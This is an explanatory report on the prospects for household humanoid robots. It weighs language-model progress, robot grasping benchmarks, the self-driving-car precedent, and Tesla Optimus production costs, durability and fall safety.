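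Figure or 1X could test Brooks's claim quite cheaply. Either company could train two copies of a model on the same recordings, one with the touch readings and one without, and have both unload wet glasses in kitchens that weren't in the recordings. Data from video and handheld grippers might be enough for most housework if the copy without touch broke no more glasses than the other. If it broke many more, much of the data companies are now collecting would be of limited use for teaching robots to handle dishes.

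## Does progress in language models bring such machines nearer?

Better language models help a robot understand requests and plan chores, but so far they have done little to improve grasping and balance. They could still bring household robots nearer indirectly, if AI takes over much of the research and engineering needed to build them.

### Assistants in phones, speakers and cars

Households already own machines that can hold a conversation. Alexa+, Amazon's voice assistant with generative AI, became available throughout the United States in February 2026. Amazon has also launched it in Mexico, the UK, Italy and Spain, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Says Rufus Gives It an Edge in Agentic Commerce Race*. Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, can find a door code in old text messages, answer questions about what is on the screen and move a meeting, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*. Tesla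 has put the chatbot Grok in its cars, and Volkswagen has put ChatGPT in its own.

Amazon says more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the 12 months to October 2026 (Modern Retail, *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping*, 2026). But Alexa for Shopping works in Amazon's app and website, so the figure does not show how many people talk to a speaker. When Alexa+ launched across the United States, Amazon had not disclosed how many people used it.

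Siri AI handles as many requests as it can on the phone and sends the harder ones to Apple's servers. Conversation, unlike balance control, can tolerate a short wait for a server. Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*, and owners can export a list of the requests that left their phone. Android Central's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* reports that Apple trained the models itself and refined them with techniques from Google's Gemini.

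### How soon a frontier model runs at home

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run language models that match the best ones of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and about twelve months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

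The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. After compression, a model with 40 billion parameters fills about two-thirds of that memory, and the text in progress and supporting software take up most of the rest. Epoch AI assumed a text of about 8,000 tokens, but some models now generate 20,000 while they reason. By the same arithmetic, a text of that length would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

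In a newer estimate, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That estimate includes models of any size, so households with one graphics card should expect to wait longer. The wait is longer still for phones. In *Pocket Power*, the investor Tunguz (2026) puts it at 23 months for a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-4o.

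The language part of a household robot can therefore run on existing hardware. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the maximum a gaming card can handle.

### The pace of frontier models in 2026

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning at 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024 and its GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

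Mathematicians have adopted these models quickly. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Ordinary office work has proved harder for the models. In November, Epoch AI tried six of them, including the two highest scorers on its index, on its own staff's tasks. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

### Moravec's paradox

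In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well on intelligence tests but lacked a small child's ability to perceive and move, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. Stephanie Zhan of the venture capital firm Sequoia, an investor in Physical Intelligence, paraphrased it at a Fortune conference (Fortune, 2025): "What looks hard is easy, but what looks easy is really hard." Robots can do backflips, yet many still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. They can learn to balance in simulation much better than they can learn to grip.

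Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox mainly to a shortage of data. Evolution made people so good at handling objects that they do it without knowing how. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone can already do it and nobody could describe it properly. A language model trained on the web therefore learns what a clean pan is but not how to scrub one. On this account, enough recordings of physical work would end the paradox.

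Physical Intelligence sells robot models, so this conclusion suits the company. Michael Posa, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, is less optimistic. He writes in *Physical Learning for Robotics* (2025) that robots cannot match even a toddler's dexterity and that the gap between robots and abstract AI is widening.

If a lack of physical data is what holds robots back, a better language model should improve a robot's planning much more than its grip. Physical Intelligence's tests fit this prediction. Without web data, its π0.5 model mainly got worse at following instructions in unfamiliar cases.

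### What carries over to a robot

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, studied the question more directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected general-purpose language models to several robots, mostly in simulation. In some tests the model had to command the movements itself, and in others it supervised a separate network that had already learned to move.

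| Task for the language model | Result |
|---|---|
| Move a simulated arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove | 0–5.5% of tasks completed, depending on the model |
| Supervise a VLA on similar tasks | Much better than direct control, but worse than the VLA alone |
| Supervise the VLA on three new tasks that it always failed alone | The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a significant share |
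| Make a simulated humanoid stand up from the floor | No model succeeded even once |

These conditions favoured the language models because the simulator paused while they generated each command. Controlling the legged robots in real time would require about 83 commands a second, but the models produced fewer than one every two seconds.

The results with the VLA suggest that a language model could help a household robot with new tasks by detecting that the usual movement is failing and suggesting another. On familiar tasks, its interference makes performance worse, and Mythos Preview lost points by overriding the VLA too often. Robot makers already use language models for the more cognitive parts of the work. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and that Elon Musk sees Grok as the future coordinator for Optimus. Such a model could determine where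 the bowls belong or which step of a recipe comes next.

Reasoning models account for much of the recent rise in Epoch AI's index, but more reasoning made no major difference to how well the Claude models handled objects. Their spatial sense was poor, and a simple pointer that measured the distance to an object helped far more, raising Mythos Preview's success on ten of the arm tasks from 6% to 32%. On a real four-legged robot, no model completed a lap of an office corridor. Grok 4.1 Fast once saw its target reflected in a glass door and steered the robot toward the door until staff stopped it.

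Newer models generally did better, most consistently when they supervised another controller. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra. But a household robot needs a dependable controller underneath the language model, and a better language model does not provide one.

### The Robot Olympics

In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday jobs that he expected to be beyond robots at the time. Each of the five events has bronze, silver and gold tasks. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had attempted most of the tasks with a model based on π0.6, which it trained further on each one.

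| Event | Hardest task done within the rules | What happened at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold: go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | None |
| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | The gripper was too wide for the sleeve of a dress shirt |
| Tools | Gold: use a key | None |
| Fingertips | Silver: pick up dog waste with a bag | The robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules |
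| Wet cleaning | Gold: wash a greasy pan | None |

The robots succeeded in 52% of trials on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings, and the sock task needed about eight. Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the tasks, without the company's earlier robot training. That model completed none and made 9% progress on average, so web knowledge was not enough, even with hours of recordings of the job.

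Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only simple grippers and cameras. His surprise deserves weight because he chose the tasks to expose those robots' limits. The results still fall well short of household use. Koetsier notes in *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports. Here's Why* that a wooden block stood in for the dog waste. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key.

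A company can easily make eight hours of recordings, but a family would find that a lot of work. Teaching a robot fifty jobs this way would take about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. A manufacturer could make the recordings once for all its customers, but only if a robot that has learned to wash one pan can also wash the pans in other kitchens, which the Olympics did not test.

### Could automated research speed up robotics?

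Some people expect language models to help in a different way, by doing the work of robotics engineers. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, describes AI that first automates AI research and later directs a rapid build-up of robots. Thousands of copies of an AI system could work at once, writing control software, building more accurate simulators and designing better robot hands. Robots would then improve quickly even if language models themselves never learned to handle objects.

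Some of this is already happening. Xiaomi, for example, labels its recordings automatically. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. Heavier use does not necessarily mean faster discoveries, however. Simulators may improve too. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that some video generators are beginning to learn how the physical world works, but that AI's move into physical spaces is still at an early stage.

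Berman and colleagues gave language models four hours, a graphics processor and a simulator in which to train controllers for walking robots. The better models produced controllers that could make a four-legged robot stand up, but none produced one that could make the humanoid stand up. Human engineers solved that problem long ago, so in mid-2026 these models were still some way from replacing a robotics team. However, four hours is a short time, and later models may do better.

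The roboticists Goldberg and Brooks emphasise that grasping is hard to simulate and touch data are scarce, obstacles that more researchers, human or artificial, would not remove quickly. The newsletter article *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* adds that testing a robot requires expensive hardware or large simulations, and that someone has to reset a real scene after each trial. A language model can answer thousands of test questions without anyone resetting a physical scene.

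Suppose a good household robot is ten years away, five for research, then five for trials, factory building and safety testing. If AI made the research ten times faster, the robot would arrive in five and a half years. Making the research a thousand times faster would save less than six months more. These figures are invented, but they show that the dispute depends largely on how much of the physical work AI can shorten or avoid.

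Routine trials are probably not the main obstacle. If a robot completes a chore 300 times without failing, its failure rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. Testing fifty chores this way, at four minutes a trial, would take one robot 1,000 hours or a hundred robots ten hours, plus the time to reset the rooms.

Rare accidents are much harder to rule out. To show with the same confidence that a robot causes a serious injury less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours without one. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would need 300 days to log those hours. Faster research could make this harder, because each major change to the software would make some of the hours already recorded less reliable as evidence.

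## What do self-driving cars show about the time from demonstration to product?

Self-driving cars took thirteen years to go from a convincing demonstration to a driverless taxi service open to the public. Six years later, almost every car that consumers can buy still needs a driver to supervise it. Cars are the best available precedent for household robots because no other mass-produced consumer machine has come as close to autonomy, but differences between the two could make robots take either more or less time to arrive.

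### From a race to half a million rides a week

In November 2007, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars on a disused air force base in California. The cars had to cover about 60 miles, obey traffic rules and deal with other vehicles. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course. A spectator could reasonably have expected driverless cars to be on sale within a few years.

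Google began its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. It started in Phoenix, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

Growth has been much faster since. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and that Waymo now serves 15 markets. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and 271 million by June 2026. They drove more than half of those 271 million miles in the last nine months.

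Waymo's fleet is still small. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants five times as many by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The business also loses money. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Empty driving adds to the cost, and state data show that nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars drive in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

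### Are the driverless cars safer than people?

Waymo calculates that its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and publishes the underlying data.

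The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, did its own analysis of an earlier, smaller data set covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

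Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who say that the average human drives an older car with fewer sensors, and that Waymo's comparison with human drivers therefore mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to crediting the driving software alone, but pedestrians benefit either way. A more important limit is that the comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with almost no snow. The evidence is strong for city streets in a few warm places, where Waymo has chosen to operate.

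### Supervised and unsupervised driving

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. The levels differ mainly in what the human has to do.

- At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.
- At Level 3, the driver can stop watching under specified conditions, but has to stay in the driver's seat and take over when the car asks.
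- At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city, and nobody has to supervise it. Waymo's cars are at this level.
- At Level 5, the car could drive anywhere a person could. No such car exists.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. More than 75% of Tesla's new cars in North America now come with FSD, according to the company's October 2026 update, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Tesla had 1.74 million paying FSD customers worldwide at the end of September, over 400 times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet.

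Tesla also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi, partly without anyone supervising the car. By the October update, its cars had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, less than 1% of Waymo's distance. Over Tesla's distance, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have seven or eight injury crashes, probably none of them serious, so Tesla's unsupervised record is still too short to show how its cars compare with people on serious injuries.

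Robotaxi operates in parts of six American metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. In the San Francisco area, every car still has a safety driver. Tesla has added the Cybercab, a two-seater designed for driverless use, to its Austin fleet. It is also making more battery cells for the Cybercab, but the October update does not include the number of Cybercabs built.

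Tesla's supervised cars have driven much further. The company claims that FSD is nine times safer than the average American driver, with about 6 million miles per major collision compared with 660,000. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that nobody has independently audited these figures, and that FSD's advantage shrinks to about threefold against manually driven Teslas with the safety features on. Because a person supervises FSD whenever it drives, the figures measure the combined safety of driver and software, and they could look excellent even if the software alone would crash often.

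No carmaker appears to have sold a Level 4 car to a private household by December 2026. IIHS describes Level 2 systems as widely available and Level 3 systems as very rare. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October that the first customer-owned cars might drive unsupervised around the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of the Robotaxi network and within its zones. An owner could then use the car to carry paying passengers in central Miami, for example, but would still have to supervise it on a trip outside the zones.

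### Musk's dates

Elon Musk has been predicting full autonomy for Tesla's cars for about a decade.

| When he spoke | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by then |
| February 2019 | Owners could probably sleep on the way by about the end of 2020 | In December 2026, owners still had to watch the road |
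| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla gave its first public robotaxi rides in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| November 2025 | China would fully approve FSD around February or March 2026 | China gave partial approval in December 2026, with hands on the wheel |
| April 2026 | Customers would "probably" get unsupervised FSD in the last quarter of 2026 | In October, Tesla gave a date of around the second quarter of 2027 |

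At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said the company was "very close" to letting owners fall asleep and wake up at their destination, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it’s still hands-on* (2026). He is already six years late on that promise. In April, Musk admitted that cars with Tesla's older HW3 computer would never drive unsupervised, although many of their owners had paid for FSD in advance.

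Musk also has a financial reason to be optimistic. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) notes that one milestone in his pay package is 10 million active FSD subscriptions. His record is a good reason to discount his dates, but not to conclude that the technology will never arrive. Tesla now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, which many doubted it could do with cameras alone.

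### Why the last errors took so long

Most driving is routine, and a car can learn the routine parts fairly quickly. The remaining errors come from a great many kinds of situations, each of them rare. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction sites. On 5 November, after hundreds of millions of miles of driving, three of its cars still drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market, according to СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

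Serious crashes are also too rare for a developer to measure safety quickly. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have a crash with a serious injury about once in 4.8 million miles, or once in five or six driving lifetimes. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, a company would need about 14 million miles without such a crash. A hundred test cars driving 200 miles a day would take almost two years to cover that distance.

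Developers therefore also track a more frequent event, the intervention, in which a person takes over from the software. If interventions happen at random and on average once every m miles, the chance of completing a trip of d miles without one is

P = e^(−d/m)

The table applies this to a ten-mile trip and to an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year.

| Miles between interventions | Ten-mile trips without one | Interventions in a year |
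|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | About one |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | One every eight years |

A car in the second row would complete 99 out of 100 demonstrations without a mistake. But its owner could not sleep while it drove, because it would need help once a month, sometimes in dangerous situations.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, provides partial evidence of how quickly cars move down the table. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares driving with other fields by the length of task an AI system can complete half the time. For driving, METR took the average distance between FSD interventions from owners' reports, converted it to time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69) to get the length of drive with a 50% chance of no intervention. That length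 doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for the equivalent measure in software, mathematics and scientific questions.

At 20 months per doubling, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years, so a car would need more than 16 years to get from the first row of the table to the last. This largely explains why the demonstrations looked finished so long before the product was ready.

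METR's data have weaknesses. Owners may use FSD only where they expect it to work well, and they may take over because the car is too slow rather than unsafe. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but could not include it because Waymo does not publish the necessary data.

In its November 2026 release notes for FSD version 15, Tesla claims that a new vision system improved the rate of "critical" interventions 25-fold. At METR's rate, an improvement that large would take nearly eight years, but version 14 had come out only 13 months earlier. Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or said what it compared the new version with, so its figure may not be comparable with METR's. If owners' reports show a similar jump in 2027, the history of self-driving would look much less discouraging for robots.

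### How far the comparison with household robots holds

A household robot has an easier job than a self-driving car in one important respect, because it moves slowly and can usually stop safely. A robot can stop halfway through folding a towel without hurting anyone, while a car that stops on a freeway endangers everyone behind it. Robots could therefore be worth buying at a level of reliability that nobody would accept in a car, although stopping helps less when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil. Epoch AI's estimate of 90% for laundry and cleaning corresponds to the first row of the table above.

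However, robot makers cannot rely as much on customers to supervise their machines. Tesla could sell an unfinished system because a driver has to sit in the car anyway, and many people find watching the road less tiring than driving. Someone who has to watch a robot wash the dishes might as well wash them. The success of supervised driving is therefore poor evidence that households will pay for supervised housework, unless the manufacturer pays a remote operator to supervise.

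Drivers also gave Tesla its training data almost for free. A car with cameras can record both the view of the road and what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. People washing dishes leave no such record, so robot developers have to pay for their training data. Tesla says its cars and Optimus now share the software that interprets images. That could help the robot recognise a glass, but driving data contain nothing about how to hold one.

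Another disadvantage for household robots is the number of tasks they must do. A car only has to drive, so one number, miles between interventions, tracks most of its progress. Developers of household robots would need a table like the one above for each chore.

Waymo simplified its problem by limiting where its cars drive. It enters a city in stages and, according to the company, offers driverless rides to its employees before the public. A robot maker cannot test every customer's home this way, but it can start with a short list of chores, as Goldberg recommends. Such a robot could go on sale years before one with human-like intelligence, much as driverless taxis arrived before Level 5 cars.

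Figure's 2026 trials in 30 unseen homes resemble the 2007 Urban Challenge. In both, the machines coped with unfamiliar places under set rules but failed often. If home robots also take 13 years to go from demonstration to product, they would arrive in 2039. This estimate rests on only one precedent, and today's developers start with far better learning methods than the 2007 teams had.

The rate of improvement is a better guide than the number of years self-driving cars took. If household robots halved their failures every 20 months, the rate METR reports for Tesla, Figure's 44% failure rate would fall to 5% in about five years and to 1% in about nine. If they halved them every four months, as fast as AI has been improving at software, the failure rate would reach 1% in less than two years. Nobody has yet measured robots on the same chores in unfamiliar homes for long enough to know which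 rate is closer.

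## Can they be made cheaply, last for years and be safe around people?

Factories can already build hundreds of humanoid robots a week, and mass production could plausibly bring the cost of each down to that of a cheap car. Their durability is much less certain, because no household humanoid has been in use long enough to show that its hands survive years of chores. The safety rules for machines that balance on two legs are still incomplete.

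Tesla's Optimus is the most useful case because Tesla is attempting the largest jump in output and Elon Musk has been fairly open about what doesn't work yet.

### Optimus goes into production

On 21 October 2026, Tesla announced that it had begun making Optimus on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in the space where it built Model S and Model X cars until May. Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year, about half the number of cars it currently delivers. It is also building a larger factory in Texas, where the long-term target is ten million.

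Tesla does not say how many robots it has made. Its October update lists Fremont as in "early ramp" but, as Infobae points out, gives no unit count or price. The best available figures come from a report by the technology news site The Information, which Electrek summarises in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026).

| Period | Optimus robots per week | Kind of figure |
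|---|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | A few dozen | Reported output, small-batch testing |
| August 2026 | Several hundred | Reported output |
| End of 2026 | More than 1,000 | Reported internal goal |
| Late 2027 or after | About 20,000 | Musk's target |

Tesla would have to double its output about every twelve weeks to get from 1,000 a week to 20,000 within a year. ETV Bharat gives the end of 2027 as the target date, but Musk said on the earnings call that it would take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance*. The end of 2027 is therefore close to the earliest date he had in mind.

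Tesla has kept most of the robots made so far in-house for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories work in supervised areas, on specific tasks that engineers have programmed. Electrek also reports that Tesla does not intend to sell the current model, V3, because the commercial version must meet stricter durability standards. Tesla says its manufacturing process is already suitable for a commercial product, which could be true even if the design is not ready.

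Musk expects to deliver Optimus to outside companies around the end of 2027, for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that he also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. Households will get the robot later, but cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* mentions no date for them. Musk has elsewhere said he wants the public to be able to buy the robot by late 2027. Tesla has not confirmed this goal, which is hard to reconcile with the plan he gave investors.

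The schedule had hardly changed by December. At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk predicted that Tesla would be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*. He added that making Optimus in volume was substantially harder than building prototypes.

At its reported rate, Tesla may already build humanoids as fast as anyone. In April, 1X's Californian factory was increasing production towards 10,000 robots a year, or about 190 a week. AgiBot shipped either about 140 or about 320 a week in the first half of 2026, depending on how one reads the published figure. But AgiBot's robots went to buyers, even if many wanted them for collecting data, while most of Tesla's did not. Chinese companies have far more experience of selling humanoids than Tesla has.

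### Ten thousand parts and two hands

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says production will go only as fast as the slowest of them. Carmakers buy most of their components from suppliers that have made similar ones for decades. "Unlike cars, there's no pre existing supply chain for robot stuff," Musk said in October, as quoted in Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*.

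A simple calculation shows why so many parts are a problem. Suppose that ten in every million parts are faulty, and that faults are independent. The share of robots with at least one faulty part is then

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

At 20,000 robots a week, inspectors would have to find and fix about 1,900 faulty ones, or 9.5%. If 100 parts in a million were faulty, 63% of the robots would need repair. Tesla does not appear to be near the lower rate, because The Information describes misaligned parts on the line and suppliers that cannot maintain quality when they make parts in large numbers.

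Chinese export restrictions have also delayed Optimus. The motors in the robot's arms have to be small and strong, and they use permanent magnets that come largely from China. Musk said the restrictions had set the programme back by two or three months, during which "we had robots with no arms". He wants to make all the parts in the United States. In September 2026, however, Tesla certified three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce components for Optimus, so for now it still relies on Chinese suppliers.

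The hands are the hardest part to make. Their fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but withstand constant rubbing with skin that does not heal, as Musk observed on the call that Lambert describes. A Tesla engineer on the same call also named custom gears as a problem, since they are not yet reliable enough. Musk says combining precision with force is one of the hardest things, as in driving a small self-tapping screw into wood, which he says no robot has demonstrated.

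### What the parts cost

Tesla has not published what an Optimus currently costs to make. Executives say only that the cost is approaching what they expect the Cybercab robotaxi to cost to make. Musk said in 2024 that the Cybercab would sell for less than $30,000, which implies that the cost of making an Optimus is approaching a figure below that.

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the materials for an earlier version of Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. If that is roughly right, Musk's plan to source everything in the United States would nearly triple the cost of materials until American suppliers could match Chinese prices. Bank of America estimated a lower cost of about $35,000 for a humanoid at the end of 2025, and expected it to fall to between $13,000 and $17,000 in the early 2030s.

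A rough breakdown is possible from other published numbers, although they describe different robots.

- **Battery.** Tesla gave its 2022 prototype a battery of 2.3 kilowatt-hours. At BloombergNEF's average price for lithium-ion packs in 2025, $108 per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $250. Even if a small custom pack costs three times as much, the battery is a minor item.
- **Computer.** Nvidia launched its Jetson Thor module, a computer for robots, in 2025 at $2,999 each for orders of at least 1,000. Tesla will use its own AI5 chip, probably for less.
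- **Actuators and hands.** An actuator is a motor with the gears, sensors and electronics that move one joint. After the battery and computer, about $42,750 of the $46,000 is left. Spread over 75 joints, that would be at most $570 each.
- **Sensors, frame and wiring.** Their cost has to come out of the same $42,750. Cameras are cheap because phones use them by the billion, but precise force sensors have no such market.

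More than half of the joints are in the hands, with 44 of 75 in NEO and 42 of 76 in Xpeng's Iron. To make a cheap humanoid, a company mainly has to make tiny actuators cheaply. Robots with two-jaw grippers avoid most of this expense, which is one reason Physical Intelligence can test on fairly inexpensive arms.

By the same calculation, the maker of a $20,000 robot has at most about $223 to spend on each joint, before assembly, shipping and any profit. 1X makes its own motors, which should help, but it has not published its costs and could be selling the first robots at a loss.

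### How far volume could cut the cost

Manufacturers usually get cheaper with practice. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described a regular pattern in aircraft factories, where cost fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. This is called a learning curve. If C₀ is the cost when a company has built N₀ units, and each doubling saves a share s, then the cost at N units is

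C = C₀ × (1 − s)^d, where d = log₂(N / N₀)

Going from a total of 20,000 robots to a million is a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost per robot by 15%, each robot would cost about 40% (0.85^5.6) of what it cost at the start.

The 15% rate is an assumption, because nobody has a long enough record of humanoid production to measure the true rate. The starting costs below are Morgan Stanley's two estimates of the cost of materials, and applying them at 20,000 units is also an assumption.

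| Saving per doubling | Cost at one million, as a share of the start | Starting from $46,000 | Starting from $131,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | $25,400 | $72,300 |
| 15% | 40% | $18,400 | $52,300 |
| 20% | 28% | $13,100 | $37,200 |

With Chinese parts, even the slowest of these rates lowers the cost of a robot's materials to the price of a modest car. Without them, making a million robots would not lower the cost that far unless American suppliers improved much faster than the assumed curve.

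The curve probably understates the final cost of a robot, because some parts won't get much cheaper. Factories already make batteries, chips and cameras in huge numbers, so another million robots would hardly change the price of those parts. If they account for $10,000 of the $46,000 and only the rest gets cheaper, the final cost at 15% per doubling is about $24,400 instead of $18,400. Redesigns also set back cost reductions. Tesla is still changing the hand, and each new version requires new tools and leads to new mistakes.

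Making the robots cheaply depends on reaching a volume of one million. At 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would build the remaining 980,000 in 49 weeks. At 1,000 a week, it would need almost 19 years. A company can pay for one or two hundred thousand robots as an investment, but it needs buyers for a million, and they will expect the robot to work even while it is still expensive.

### How long does a robot have to last?

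The price of a robot means little unless you know how long it will last. Suppose a family pays $20,000 for one and uses it two hours a day.

| Lifetime | Hours of work | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 730 | $27.40 |
| 3 years | 2,190 | $9.13 |
| 10 years | 7,300 | $2.74 |

Tripling the lifetime saves as much per hour as cutting the price by two-thirds. These figures are per hour the robot works, and they leave out repairs and electricity. If the robot takes three times as long as a person, it costs about $27 over three years of use for each hour of a person's housework it replaces.

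Lambert reports that Musk said Tesla still has to make sure Optimus does not wear out after a month. Musk did not say how many hours a day he meant. If he meant continuous factory work, a month is 720 hours, about as much as a household would use the robot in a year. The robot would therefore last longer in a home than in a factory, but a year is still a short life for something that costs as much as a car.

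Touch sensors may be the weakest point. Musk said it is hard to make one that deforms like skin and does not break "after a few thousand cycles". A robot that grasps something every 15 seconds for two hours a day makes 480 grasps daily, so a sensor good for 5,000 would last about ten days. To last through the three-year warranty that 1X gives with NEO, a sensor would need to withstand about 525,000. Replaceable fingertips would help a great deal, and a household might accept changing them every few months, as it does the brushes of a robot vacuum.

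The joints inside the arms and legs are harder to replace. If they fail at random and at the same constant rate, the average time between failures for the whole robot is

T(robot) = T(joint) / n

where n is the number of joints. For a robot with 75 joints to break down only once a year, at 730 hours of use, each joint has to run for 54,750 hours on average between failures. That is more than six years without a pause. Real joints do not all work equally hard, and a robot can often carry on with a stiff finger, so the requirement for most of them is lower. For a knee it may be higher.

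Robots are easier to repair in a factory, which can keep a technician and spare parts nearby, than in a home, where the seller has to send somebody or take the robot away. This is a good reason for Tesla to start with industrial customers, whatever the state of its software. The first few thousand robots in use will also give it better data on wear than laboratory tests can.

### Why switching it off is dangerous

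Cutting the power makes most machines safe, but it makes a two-legged humanoid fall, because the robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints. An industrial robot arm stops when it loses power because brakes lock its joints, and a robot vacuum cleaner stops where it is.

The fall can be serious even for a light robot. If NEO, at 30 kg and 168 cm, toppled like a stiff rod of even weight, its energy on reaching the floor would be

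E = mgL/2 = 30 × 9.8 × 1.68 / 2 ≈ 250 joules

This is roughly the energy of a 5 kg weight dropped from five metres. The top of the rod would hit the ground at √(3gL), or 7 metres per second (25 km/h). A real robot would bend as it fell, and NEO's soft body would absorb some of the impact. A robot twice as heavy would carry twice the energy, and a robot of any weight could be holding a pan of boiling water when it fell.

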